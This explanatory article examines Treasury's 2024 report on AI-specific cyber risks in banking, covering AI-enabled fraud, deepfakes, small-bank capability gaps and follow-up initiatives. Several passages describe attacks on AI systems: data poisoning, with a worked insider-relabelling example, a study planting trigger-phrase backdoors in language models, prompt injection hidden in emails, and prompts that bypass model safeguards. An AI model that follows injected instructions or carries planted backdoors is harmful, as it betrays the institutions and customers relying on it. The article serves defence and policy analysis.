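# The U.S. Treasury's March 2024 report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in financial services

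## What is the report, and on what evidence does it rest?

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) is a report on how American financial firms use artificial intelligence against hackers and fraudsters, how criminals use it against those firms, and what the firms can do about it. Treasury published it on 27 March 2024, after 42 interviews in late 2023. Treasury found that banks had used older kinds of AI for security and fraud work for years but were moving slowly with generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code modelled on its training data. It expected that criminals would probably have the advantage at first. It also found that small institutions were falling behind large ones in building AI systems and in holding enough records of past fraud to train them.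 The report ends with ten next steps for Treasury, other agencies and the industry.

### The order behind it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. One sentence of the order gave the Secretary of the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how banks and other financial firms could best handle the security risks that AI brings (Federal Register, 2023). Treasury published the report on 27 March 2024, one day before the deadline.

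The neighbouring clauses went further than Treasury's own instruction, which only required it to publish a description of good practice. Homeland Security had 180 days to work the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. White House officials were then to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

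Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection produced the report, according to the accompanying press release (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2024). Through this office, Treasury acts as the "sector risk management agency" for finance, the federal department that helps a critical industry protect itself. The office does not examine banks or write rules for them, which partly explains the report's tone.

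Biden's instruction does not mention fraud. Treasury added it because banks' experience with AI fraud detection offers lessons for managing AI's security risks, and because fraud detection and cybersecurity are merging now that so much fraud starts with a security gap.

The report does not cover consumer and investor protection, financial stability, or disparate impact (the harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to one group more than others). It also mostly leaves out bias and false outputs. Treasury took no position on whether AI in finance needs new laws, rules or guidance. It returned to some of these topics in December 2024 with a second report, based on a public request for comments. In *Treasury Releases Report on the Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the department named data privacy, bias and third-party providers among the risks that AI could amplify.

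### Whom Treasury interviewed

Two bodies appear throughout this account. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), established in 2002, is a non-profit through which trade associations, market utilities and the most critical financial firms work with government on the sector's security. Federal and state financial regulators coordinate through the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC). In 2023 Treasury also set up a Cloud Executive Steering Group, chaired by industry leaders, to follow up an earlier report on cloud computing.

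Treasury found its interviewees with help from the steering group's private-sector members and several FSSCC committees. An annex gives 42 names in alphabetical order. Sorted by type, they look like this:

| Type | Number | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Large banks | 10 | Ally, Bank of America, Capital One, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, PNC, Truist, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo |
| Small banks | 4 | Chesapeake, Lewis & Clark, Optus, Passumpsic |
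| Credit unions | 1 | Northwest Preferred |
| Core providers | 2 | FIS, Fiserv |
| Technology firms | 6 | Amazon Web Services, DXC, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| Security, anti-fraud and data firms | 5 | Bitsight, Darktrace Federal, Moody's, Quantexa, Trail of Bits |
| Consultancies | 2 | Accenture, Oliver Wyman |
| Trade associations | 4 | American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute, IIF, SIFMA |
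| Industry security bodies | 2 | FS-ISAC, the FSSCC's research and development committee |
| Public bodies | 2 | FinCEN, NIST |
| Others | 4 | DTCC, FinRegLab, Mastercard, TIAA |

(Core providers run basic banking systems, such as deposits, loans and payments, for other institutions. FS-ISAC is the sector's exchange for information on cyberthreats.)

Two of the 42 participants are public bodies, although the press release describes them all as "companies". One of the two, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), is a bureau of Treasury itself, even though the annex is titled "External Participants".

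Treasury's list includes only five small lenders, although most of the sector's thousands of institutions are far smaller than JPMorgan Chase. Treasury also describes what "many midsize financial institutions" reported, but it is hard to tell which names on the list those are. Technology, security and consulting firms, many of which sell AI or advice about it, outnumber the small lenders by more than two to one.

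The list of participants includes no representatives of bank customers and none of the agencies that examine banks for safety and soundness, though agencies in the FBIIC advised Treasury on the chapter about existing regulation. Of the companies that make the best-known generative models, Google and Microsoft took part but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

Participants knew that the interviews were a chance to be heard. Soon after publication, IBM (2024) told clients in a post that its cloud team had engaged with Treasury so that the concerns of its council of financial-services customers "were heard and incorporated into the overall report". This is a normal and proper part of consultation, but it means that some of the testimony came from people with a position to advance.

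The FSSCC contributed more to the evidence than any single company. Its research and development committee held discussions in the autumn of 2023 to inform Treasury, invited Treasury to sit in, and published the results in a February 2024 paper, which Treasury reprinted as an annex. The committee is also one of the 42 participants. Its paper is part description and part lobbying, as the committee asked regulators for "a more dynamic regulatory approach" and warned against "overly restrictive oversight". The paper and the main text agree on most things, but this adds little support for their claims because both draw on the same circle of firms.

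### How much weight the interviews can bear

Treasury wrote that the report reflects participants' perceptions and "is not intended as an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage or terminology". The law firm Debevoise, in *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 1)* (2024), called it a "digest" of what industry stakeholders had shared, which seems about right.

In interviews like these, a security chief can describe an arrangement that no bank would publish. If several banks describe the same arrangement, it exists and somebody thought it worth paying for. Interviews also show what practitioners worry about and where they misunderstand each other.

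The interviews are a poor measure of how common anything is. Treasury wrote of "most", "many", "several" and "some" institutions and almost never gave a number, so a reader cannot tell how many "several" means. Even with exact counts, 42 participants chosen with the industry's help would not be a representative sample. Interviews also cannot establish whether the tools work. The FSSCC committee wrote of "transformative results" from AI in fraud detection without citing a test or a loss figure.

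One of the unanimous answers Treasury reported deserves particular caution. Treasury wrote that "every participant" thought existing domestic regulation left room for prudent innovation. Firms have reasons to avoid criticizing their regulators when talking to a government department, and "every participant" presumably includes two government agencies, NIST and FinCEN.

Most of the report's figures on losses come from outside publications, and each needs checking. Treasury first puts the cost of synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals invent a person using real people's data, at more than $6 billion a year. It later attributes what appears to be the same figure to an Auriemma Group estimate for 2016, so a number that reads as current was at least seven years old. Treasury also cites an IBM study that put the average cost of a data breach in 2023 at $4.45 million and found lower costs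 among organisations that used AI and automation to detect risk. IBM sells such tools. Firms that can afford them may well be better defended in other ways, so the finding does not show that AI reduced the costs.

### How banks used AI in late 2023

Despite those limits, the interviews give a fairly detailed picture of the AI in use. Fraud detection is the oldest use. A wide range of institutions told Treasury that they had used AI, including machine learning, for this purpose for more than a decade.

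Earlier fraud-detection systems relied on rules written by people, deny lists, and device fingerprints, which identify the phone or computer behind a request. A rule might hold any large transfer to a new payee. Fraudsters learn what amount triggers the rule and stay just under it. A machine-learning system instead uses past transactions to find combinations of features that went with fraud, perhaps an odd hour together with a new device and an unfamiliar payee. It then scores each new transaction by how closely it fits those combinations. How well this works depends heavily on the amount, variety and quality of the transaction records.

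The institutions began using AI for cybersecurity later, some of them "several years ago." The older method is signature matching, in which security software scans the programs on a computer for patterns and compares them with a large database of known malware. This method is dependable against known threats but weak against new ones, since even a slightly altered virus may no longer match its entry. It is weaker still against an intruder who brings no malware and uses the system's own administration tools, which are legitimate programs and do not belong in the database.

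Anomaly detection software models normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. If an employee's account that normally opens a few dozen customer files a day copies ten thousand of them one night, the software would flag it, even though no signature exists for that behaviour. The drawback is that unusual behaviour is often innocent, and staff must look into the false alarms. Banks described adding these methods to products they already had, such as firewalls, intrusion detection and the protective software on employees' laptops. Treasury wrote that AI tools were "replacing or augmenting" signature matching, which is still useful because it is the easiest way to catch a known virus.

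Interviewees, however, called generative AI expensive, still developing, and very hard to validate for "high-assurance" uses, where a bank must have strong grounds to trust the output. So firms began where a mistake would do little harm, with assistants that help programmers write code and with pilots for research and report-writing. According to the FSSCC committee, only a few larger institutions had used generative AI in cybersecurity, and only in a limited way. One institution had built an AI tool to do the initial sorting of suspicious emails, which left its analysts with fewer false positives, but people still checked the results.

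Most of the firms also used enterprise versions of these models instead of the public ones. They ran them inside their own portion of a cloud provider's network, where they had more control over what happened to the data staff typed in. Some small institutions did not appear to be using generative AI.

Several institutions used retrieval-augmented generation, which makes a general model answer from a bank's own documents. The bank picks a ready-made model, open or closed. It converts its documents into vectors (lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together) and stores them in a database. When an employee asks a question, the system finds the passages nearest to it and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval does not change the model itself, but some banks might also fine-tune an open model, that is, train it a little further. Treasury mentions only non-sensitive data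 for this step. Retrieval makes answers more relevant but does not guarantee that they are right, and the bank also has to protect the document database from data poisoning, the corruption of data that a model learns from or relies on.

All of this describes late 2023 and quickly became dated. In 2026 Paras Malik, Treasury's chief AI officer, said in a department release that adoption was "moving from experimentation to implementation". Another announcement from that year, *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series*, describes AI as increasingly embedded in core functions, including credit underwriting. Both statements come from officials promoting adoption, who are not neutral, and neither gives a percentage. Still, they show little of the hesitation found throughout the 2023 interviews.

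### Legal standing, and what happened to the order

The U.S. Department of the Treasury stated on the day of release that the report "does not impose any requirements", and the report neither endorses nor discourages the use of AI. Even so, a month later Debevoise's lawyers were advising financial institutions to adopt the practices it describes as preparation for further regulation.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110, the order that had instructed Treasury to write the report (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025).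 The new order singles out two budget-office memoranda for revision and does not mention the Treasury report. Treasury had already written the report when the original order was revoked, and the report contained no requirements to repeal.

Trump's second order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House released one in July 2025. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) reports that the plan led to the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG). The group was a partnership between the FBIIC and the FSSCC that brought senior executives from financial institutions together with federal and state regulators. In February 2026, *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* stated that the group had finished its work and that six resources would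 follow. According to *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector*, these include an AI Lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services.

Both announcements credit the action plan, and neither mentions the March 2024 report. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov, however, presented the initiative as a successor to Treasury's 2024 reports. The AIEOG's topics included fraud, digital identity, data practices and transparency, all of which appear in the ten next steps of 2024. There was also some overlap in participants. One of the group's executive members was William Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, a bank that Treasury had interviewed in 2023.

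## Which AI attacks and frauds does the report describe, and what defences does it advise?

The report covers both attacks in which criminals use AI against banks and attacks on the AI that banks run. In late 2023, most of the banks' representatives said that successful attacks so far had mainly involved false identities and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or access. Only a few institutions had started to examine attacks unique to AI systems.

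### Attacks made with AI

Treasury listed four ways attackers use AI, starting with social engineering. A language model can write a convincing email in the recipient's language and include details from their social media posts. This helps with phishing, where a message lures someone into giving up a password, and with business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. The FSSCC committee named "WormGPT", a modified open-source model that criminals used to get around the usual restrictions, and noted that phishing emails now had fewer typos.

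Bad spelling is therefore no longer much of a warning sign. In *Treasury's Report on AI (Part 2)* (2024), the law firm Debevoise advises training employees to notice whether a request is urgent or secret, names a new account, or asks them to skip a control. It also suggests an extra check before any large transfer to a new account.

Criminals can also use AI to write malware. A model can quickly produce slightly altered viruses, which signature matching tends to miss. Many participants expected the effect to be limited at first to less sophisticated malware. Treasury's example, a fake copy of a bank's website that collects customers' passwords, is closer to phishing than to malware. The defence against new variants is anomaly detection, which banks were already adding.

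The third use is finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. Developers and testers use the same tools to find and fix flaws, so safety depends on whether they fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers need a month to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, and a bank installs fixes every two weeks. If AI cuts the month to a day, the same schedule leaves the bank exposed. Debevoise recommends "zero trust" designs, which check every request, even from inside the network, so that an intruder who gets through one flaw cannot go far.

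Finally, a criminal could spread false stories about a bank while attacking it, using AI-made images, audio or video to make the stories believable. Treasury's chapter on best practices does not cover disinformation. Debevoise suggests that firms digitally sign official messages so that people can check where they came from, and that firms rehearse getting false stories taken down.

Treasury noted that researchers had already used carefully written prompts to bypass the safeguards that makers of generative models publicly said they had built against such uses.

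### Did attackers gain the advantage?

Treasury expected attackers to have the advantage "at least initially", because they would outpace and outnumber their targets. It also reported that many industry experts thought banks could manage most of these risks like other IT risks. These views are compatible because AI can speed up familiar attacks and let more people, including unskilled ones, carry them out, while existing types of defence remain appropriate. Debevoise's lawyers thought Treasury's account of the threats "did not break new ground".

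In May 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) told banks to fix technical flaws faster because of AI, while U.S. regulators had set no formal expectations, according to Pape (2026) in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. The ECB followed with a mandate on AI and cybersecurity in October. In *What the European Central Bank's October 2026 AI cyber mandate means*, Yubico says that security teams now have minutes to respond, where they once had weeks, and that the latest models can find unknown flaws and build attacks on them. Yubico sells security keys, so it has an interest in alarming banks.

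Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CBS in November 2026 that banks had long been leaders in cybersecurity and that consumers should not worry about their safety as AI advances, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

Treasury's first prediction looks right, though the word "initially" may be wrong, because a major supervisor was still telling banks to hurry more than two years later. The experts' view holds up less well, because although fixing software flaws is ordinary IT work, a bank that has to do it in hours may need different staff and testing, and more willingness to take systems offline. None of this evidence, including the supervisor's warning, shows how many banks criminals have broken into with AI's help.

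### Attacks on a bank's own AI

Treasury considered AI more vulnerable than traditional software to attacks on data, because a machine-learning system's behaviour depends on the data it learned from. Someone who changes that data can change the system's behaviour without touching its code. An attacker could tamper with the source data, the training and test sets, a ready-made model from outside, the prompts, or the database from which a model retrieves documents. Insiders are a particular danger because they are more likely to have direct access.

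Treasury sorted these attacks into four types. Most of the specific defences below come from Debevoise, as Treasury's own advice was more general.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data, or the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), so that it fails or behaves as the attacker wants | Restrict and log access to data and models; protect training and test sets |
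| Data leakage during inference | Questions a working model until its answers reveal confidential information | Apply the bank's internal access limits to the data the model can use; test for leaks |
| Evasion | Shapes an input so that a working model gets it wrong | Train and test the model on deceptive inputs; have people review decisions |
| Model extraction | Sends many queries and builds a working copy from the answers | Limit how much one user can learn in a session; hire testers to try it |

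A stolen copy of a model saves the thief the cost of building one, and a fraudster can also study it in private to find out what the original would miss.

To illustrate poisoning, suppose a bank trains a fraud model on 100,000 past transfers, each labelled honest or fraudulent. Of these, 250 are large payments to a new payee, sent within an hour of a tiny payment to the same payee. Fraudsters made 200 of them and honest customers made 50, so the model scores the pattern as about 80% likely to be fraud. The bank holds any transfer that scores above 50%. Now a dishonest employee relabels 180 of the 200 frauds as honest. Only 20 of the 250 transfers are still labelled as fraud, so the retrained model scores the pattern at 8% and the bank lets such transfers through.

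The employee has changed fewer than one record in 500, and the damage is hard to see. In a test on 100,000 correctly labelled transfers with the same mix, the model now misses 200 frauds but no longer stops 50 honest customers, so its overall accuracy falls by 0.15 percentage points. If the employee relabels the test records in the same way, the model's accuracy appears to rise. This is why Treasury told banks to extend their data security to test data, which they might once have regarded as low risk. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of fraud, against records the employee could not alter, would also expose the problem.

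Language models can be vulnerable to a far smaller share of bad data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught them to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed percentage of the data, and adding clean text is a weak defence. The planted behaviours were simple, such as producing gibberish, and the models were small by 2026 standards. Planting behaviour useful to a fraudster could be harder.

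Treasury's definition of evasion, in which attackers "corrupt a model" by giving it a strategic query or input, is confusing because it makes evasion sound like poisoning. NIST, whose taxonomy Treasury cites, describes evasion as altering the input to a system already in use. Its example is someone adding marks to a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit sign. In Debevoise's banking example, a loan applicant manipulates how they present their data to get an AI system's approval. A bank could discover tampered weights by comparing its model with a saved copy, but this check wouldn't reveal an evasion attack, which leaves the model unchanged. The taxonomy's newer edition, NIST (2025), sorts attacks partly by the stage in a system's life at which they occur, which helps distinguish evasion from poisoning.

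Treasury's four types also leave out prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions that a language model follows against its owner's wishes. The attacker can enter them directly or hide them in an email or web page that the model reads while doing something else. The FSSCC paper in the annex mentions the problem in one sentence. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), published a month before Treasury's report by FS-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing body, covers both forms and separately lists the danger of giving AI systems excessive permissions. Such permissions make prompt injection more dangerous, because a hidden instruction that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make a system with access to payments send money.

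Even without an attacker, employees can leak data by pasting it into a chatbot. If a bank already forbids staff to enter customer information or company files into search engines or other external systems, Treasury advises applying the same rule to generative AI.

Treasury also wanted banks to consider security while designing an AI system, because problems are harder to fix later. A small change may require retraining or retuning the model, and frequent security patches become more complicated once other systems depend on it. Banks should therefore give vendors their security requirements before delivery and ask about the data and models the vendors use. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint government publication available through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), takes the advice on data further by setting out the risks to data at different phases of an AI system's life and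 recommending protections.

### Cloned voices and invented people

The banks' representatives consistently named impersonation as a chief concern. Treasury gave two cases. In one, which became public in 2019, fraudsters reportedly used AI to clone a chief executive's voice and asked a British subsidiary to pay a supplier. The company lost nearly $250,000. The fraudsters tried again, but their victims no longer believed them. In the other, in 2024, an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The two cases show that impersonation can deceive people doing their ordinary jobs, but not how common such frauds are.

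Cloning a voice has since become very easy. *FIFAI II*, a workshop report from Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, notes that modern AI can imitate someone's voice from seconds of audio. It also warns that criminals can use deepfakes in remote hiring to place their own people inside a firm.

Treasury illustrates the scale of the problem with figures from FinCEN, its financial crimes bureau. About 1.6 million of the 3.8 million reports that financial institutions filed with FinCEN in 2021, or 42%, concerned identity, and those reports described $212 billion in suspicious activity. Treasury's footnote dates the analysis to January 2022, but FinCEN published it two years later, according to Orrick's *FinCEN report on identity fraud in 2021 outlines statistics and processes* (2024).

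The $212 billion does not measure losses. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* says the amounts may include attempted transactions, payments that nobody made, and duplicates, such as the same money counted both arriving and leaving. FinCEN also defined identity broadly enough to include forged cheques, money laundering through third parties and employees who abuse their access. The reports date from 2021, before ChatGPT and today's cheap voice cloning, so they contain almost no information about generative AI.

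FinCEN's later figures are higher. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Brings Challenges and Opportunities for Digital Identity in Financial Services*, identity-related reports made up almost three quarters of the reports banks filed in 2023, and about half of the value. These figures cover only banks, while the 42% covers every type of institution, so some of the increase may come from that difference.

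The FBI's complaint centre is a better guide to money actually lost. In 2024 it recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime of all kinds, including about $2.8 billion from business email compromise. These totals cover frauds with and without AI, and exclude losses that victims did not report.

Synthetic identity fraud may have no single victim to complain. The fraudster opens accounts in an invented person's name, behaves like a good customer to build a credit record, then takes out large loans and disappears. Treasury cited a Wakefield Research survey in which 87% of companies had given credit to synthetic customers, and 61% of those companies had offered it without being asked. The survey also found that such fraud had grown by 17% over the two years to October 2023.

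Deduce, a company that sells identity-fraud detection, commissioned the survey, and the researchers could not tie the growth to AI. Treasury wrote only that generative AI "may" let fraudsters create more sophisticated identities. This is plausible because a model can produce a face, documents and a believable history for someone who does not exist, but the report's evidence does not establish it.

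### Stronger proof of identity

Banks have to establish a customer's identity when they open an account and confirm it at each login. For logins, many had moved to recognising a customer's voice, face or typing rhythm. Treasury observed that people considered these the best methods available, but that AI could now imitate these traits. Even a live video call with a client the bank knows might no longer be enough to confirm their identity.

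Codes sent by text message are a poor replacement. A criminal can take over the victim's phone number, or capture the code on a fake login page and enter it on the bank's real site within seconds. Treasury noted that NIST had recommended phasing out text-message codes years before, and pointed banks to physical security keys, passkeys in an app and other methods that need no password. A passkey keeps a secret on the customer's device and uses it to answer a challenge from the bank's real website. The customer never sees a code, so a caller with a cloned voice cannot talk them into reading one out.

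The better options cost more, so Treasury suggested matching the strength of the check to the risk, with particular care over money transfers. It also warned banks against switching off supporting checks such as location and device fingerprints. *Future-Proof Access*, published in 2026 by ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, gives much the same advice. It adds that an organisation should decide, before handing out keys, how people who lose them will regain access.

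None of this would have prevented the $25 million loss in Hong Kong, because the employee was real and had authority to make the payment, so a stronger login would have let them through. A second check through a separate channel, such as calling the finance chief back on a known number, might have worked. Banks can also delay suspicious payments. Jagtiani, in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise*, argues that AI's main value in fraud prevention is spotting uncertainty early and delaying risky transactions so that a person has time to think. The article suggests that this could prevent more losses than perfect real-time prediction alone. This is a proposal rather than a test result, but it fits the Hong Kong case better than passkeys do.

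Strong logins do not stop synthetic identities either, because the fraudster sets up the login for the invented customer. The weakness is in how accounts are opened. Treasury said that banks verify remote customers by digitising "a patchwork of largely paper-based" government documents. A digital credential, such as a driver's licence on a phone, would let a bank check the issuer's electronic signature instead of judging a photograph of a plastic card. The fraudster would then first have to deceive the licensing authority into issuing a credential for the invented person.

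Treasury listed digital identity among its ten next steps, but promised only to keep monitoring the technology, share information and support other agencies' work. NIST was considering mobile driver's licences for its identity guidelines, and the Transportation Security Administration was testing them at airports. Treasury acknowledged that digital credentials differ in security and privacy, and that some people might find them hard to obtain or use.

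Two years later the AIEOG, the partnership of regulators and financial firms, produced two more practical papers on identity. More than 130 experts contributed, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partnership to Help Financial Services Firms Address Gen AI-Related Cyber Risks*. The paper for financial institutions describes ten attack tactics in three groups. Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* lists the groups as deepfake impersonation, synthetic identities, and AI agents that carry out attacks for criminals. Treasury's 2024 report does not discuss AI agents. The paper also includes a maturity model, which sets out improvements in stages so that a small institution can start with what it can afford.

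A separate AIEOG paper on AI-enhanced fraud covers the main attacks, staff and customer education, technical controls, and how to respond to a deepfake incident, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026). The response guidance adds to Treasury's own best practices, which concentrated on preventing impersonation and had little on what a bank should do after an impersonation succeeds.

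The companion identity paper sets out 20 actions for policymakers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, banks hesitate to adopt passkeys and mobile driver's licences because they are unsure whether the rules on checking customers' identities allow them. In a later report to Congress under the GENIUS Act, a law on digital assets, Treasury pledged to issue guidance on using digital credentials in those checks. It also said it would explore legislation to encourage digital identity tools, perhaps with grants for states and small businesses. The Better Identity Coalition, which co-chaired the AIEOG's identity work, had made both a priority.

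## Why does the report say small institutions are falling behind large ones?

In late 2023, large banks were building AI systems as well as buying them, while small banks and credit unions mostly had to buy theirs. The U.S. Department of the Treasury called this a "capability gap" and wrote that it appeared to be widening. The department also described a "fraud data divide", meaning small institutions have too few records of past fraud to train a detection model, even if they could afford to build one.

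### What a small bank lacks

The most obvious shortage at small institutions is staff. One firm told Treasury it had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention, and some of the world's largest banks said they employed hundreds of AI developers. AI suppliers said larger firms had brought them thousands of possible uses for AI. Smaller firms said they did not have the IT resources or expertise to develop models, so they relied entirely on outside companies.

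Large banks also have more customers and therefore more records, which they can use to train their own models from scratch or fine-tune commercial ones.

Cloud computing adds to large institutions' advantage. A bank that already keeps its records with a cloud provider can rent computing power there and train a model on them, while a bank with records on older machines has to move them first. Treasury thought small firms could close the gap if they managed this move. It also thought the experience of early movers might make the move quicker for the rest, though the early movers would still have had longer to experiment.

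Many small banks also rely on a core provider to run their basic systems, and the provider holds their records. Some smaller institutions told Treasury that they had trouble getting their own data from these companies. That makes the other shortages harder to fix, because a newly hired data scientist can do little without the bank's records. Treasury did not explain whether the obstacle was price, file formats or contract terms, and each would need a different remedy.

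This is limited evidence for a claim about the whole sector, because the figure of 400 employees comes from one firm and Treasury interviewed only five small lenders. It is still easy to believe that small institutions are behind, since a bank with a few dozen employees can't put 400 people on fraud models. The claim that the gap is "widening" is harder to support, because it describes a change over time and Treasury held its interviews within a few months.

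The gap also concerns banks' ability to build their own models, which is not a direct measure of how well they are protected. A small bank that buys a good fraud model may stop as much fraud as a large bank that wrote its own. The best evidence on protection would be a comparison of fraud losses per dollar of payments at large and small banks, which Treasury did not publish. It did argue that building a model in-house gives a bank more control over development and testing, and better access to the data needed to monitor the model later.

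### Two banks and one rare fraud

A hypothetical example shows why the number of records matters so much. Suppose one in every 10,000 transactions is fraudulent at both a large bank and a small one, and one in 20 of those frauds is of a particular rare kind. Each bank sets aside a fifth of these cases to test its model and trains it on the rest.

| Invented figures for one year | Large bank | Small bank |
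|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 2 billion | 2 million |
| Frauds of all kinds | 200,000 | 200 |
| Cases of the rare fraud | 10,000 | 10 |
| Cases for training | 8,000 | 8 |
| Cases for testing | 2,000 | 2 |

Eight cases are too few to separate a pattern from a coincidence. If one gang committed five of them using the same model of phone, the small bank's system might learn to look for that phone and miss the next gang. Testing would not reliably reveal the problem, because with two test cases the measured detection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

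The small bank could wait ten years and collect 100 cases, but by then the early ones would describe tricks that criminals had abandoned. If it pooled its records with 99 similar banks, it would have 1,000 cases from a single year. Pooling has limits because customers in a farming town have different habits from customers in Manhattan, so a pattern that looks suspicious in one place may be ordinary in the other.

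Treasury's main evidence for the benefit of having a lot of data again comes from a single firm, which estimated that models trained entirely on its own historical data had reduced fraud activity by 50%. Treasury did not give the period, the starting level of fraud or the method behind the estimate, so other changes at the firm may account for part of the fall.

Cheaper AI would only partly help small institutions catch up. A small bank could afford to use generative AI for routine office tasks, but a general-purpose model has not been trained on the bank's own fraud cases.

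### Why banks shared threat data but not fraud data

Banks share cyberthreat information under well-established industry standards, and the sector has had an information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, since 1999. Banks were also increasingly giving anonymised data to security vendors, who used it to improve the detection software they sold to all their customers. But Treasury found little sharing of fraud data apart from certain efforts in banking. No clearinghouse could pass that data quickly to institutions of all sizes.

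Treasury said little about the reasons for the difference, but much of it probably comes from the kind of data involved. A cyberthreat warning mostly describes the attacker, such as the internet address behind a break-in or the pattern of a piece of malware, while a fraud record describes a customer's payments and habits. Large banks may also see little to gain from sharing. In the invented example, the large bank would contribute records of 200,000 frauds to a shared pool and receive 200 from the small bank.

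The law is also less clear for fraud. American Banker's *Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud* explains that Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets financial institutions share information about possible money laundering or terrorist funding. A bank's lawyers may therefore have to decide whether a particular fraud falls under the section. The uncertainty remained two years later, when Schuster (2026) asked Congress in written testimony to the House of Representatives to clarify and expand Section 314(b) for fraud. Schuster also complained of friction from state privacy and AI laws.

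Treasury wrote that addressing privacy concerns would require strong data protection. Industry representatives were also concerned that old fraud cases might over-represent certain demographic groups. If a bank had investigated one group more often, it would have found more of that group's frauds, and a model trained on those cases would keep flagging the group. A shared pool of cases could spread one bank's bias to every bank that trained on it.

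The firms suggested anonymising data and being more open about how algorithms work. Anonymised data is suitable for training models but less so for urgent warnings, because a bank trying to stop a payment to a fraudster needs to know which account to block.

### Does blocked fraud move to smaller banks?

Treasury wrote that fraud blocked by large firms' models "would likely shift to more vulnerable corners of the sector", such as smaller institutions. It cited no evidence for this.

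The claim is reasonable for some kinds of fraud. A criminal with an invented identity can apply for a loan anywhere, and will presumably try a small lender after a large one refuses. Other frauds are harder to move. A criminal who steals a large bank customer's password cannot use it at a credit union where that customer has no account. If the large bank blocks the attempt, the criminal may give up or try another trick on the same person. A researcher could test the claim by tracking fraud losses at small banks in the months after large competitors introduced new models.

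Several interviewees warned that the sector might consolidate into larger institutions. In their account, fraudsters turn to small banks, which then lose more to fraud and spend more on defending against it, and some eventually sell themselves to larger banks. Treasury reported only that this "may" happen. Banks merge for many other reasons, and the argument holds only if fraud costs are large enough to affect the decision. Treasury also did not say whether these interviewees were small banks worried about their future or companies selling fraud defenses.

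### Depending on vendors, and on their vendors

Small institutions buy their AI, so much of their risk lies with suppliers. Suppose a credit union buys a fraud tool from its core provider (a "third party" in industry terms), which built the tool on another company's model (a "fourth party"). If that company updates the model, the tool may start scoring transactions differently. The credit union might find out only when customers complain or fraud gets through.

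Large banks use vendors too, and many institutions of all sizes told Treasury that some of their AI came from fourth parties. Treasury advised banks to ask their vendors to:

- disclose how far their products use AI, and report any material change;
- give notice when they update a product that uses AI;
- describe the life cycle of the model and its data, if AI is a significant part of the product;
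- explain how the AI could affect the bank's customers, and how the bank can explain this to them;
- describe their security practices, including how they find and patch flaws in the systems that host the AI;
- describe any models from other companies inside the product.

It also suggested asking how long the vendor keeps the bank's data and how it validates its models.

The FSSCC committee reported that vendors varied in how much they told banks about their testing and their handling of bias. A bank the size of JPMorgan Chase has more bargaining power than a bank with one branch, so it can presumably insist on an answer. Treasury pointed institutions to a vendor evaluation guide and assessment tool that FS-ISAC had published in February 2024, so small banks at least don't have to devise their own questions.

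A bank remains responsible for work it hands to a vendor. Treasury noted that when a vendor's product is poorly documented, the bank can partly compensate by checking the product's results often and in depth. This is harder for a small bank because it has few fraud records for testing a model, just as it has few for training one. If it has only two cases of a rare fraud, it cannot tell whether a vendor's model is good or poor at detecting it.

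A bank also needs staff who can understand the vendor's answers. Treasury found that legal and compliance teams, as well as IT departments, lacked AI skills. It feared that AI was changing too fast for many institutions to catch up, which would leave most of them entirely reliant on outside companies to develop or install it. It recommended training for particular roles, guidance for less skilled users, and some instruction for every employee. This was the only one of the report's ten next steps for which Treasury promised no action of its own.

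### Attempts to share fraud data

The American Bankers Association planned to launch a fraud information exchange in the first half of 2024. Paul Benda, who ran its work on fraud and cybersecurity, told American Banker that when a bank discovered a business email compromise, it would use the exchange to send other banks key details of the suspected fraudster's account in near real time, so that they could stop money from going out.

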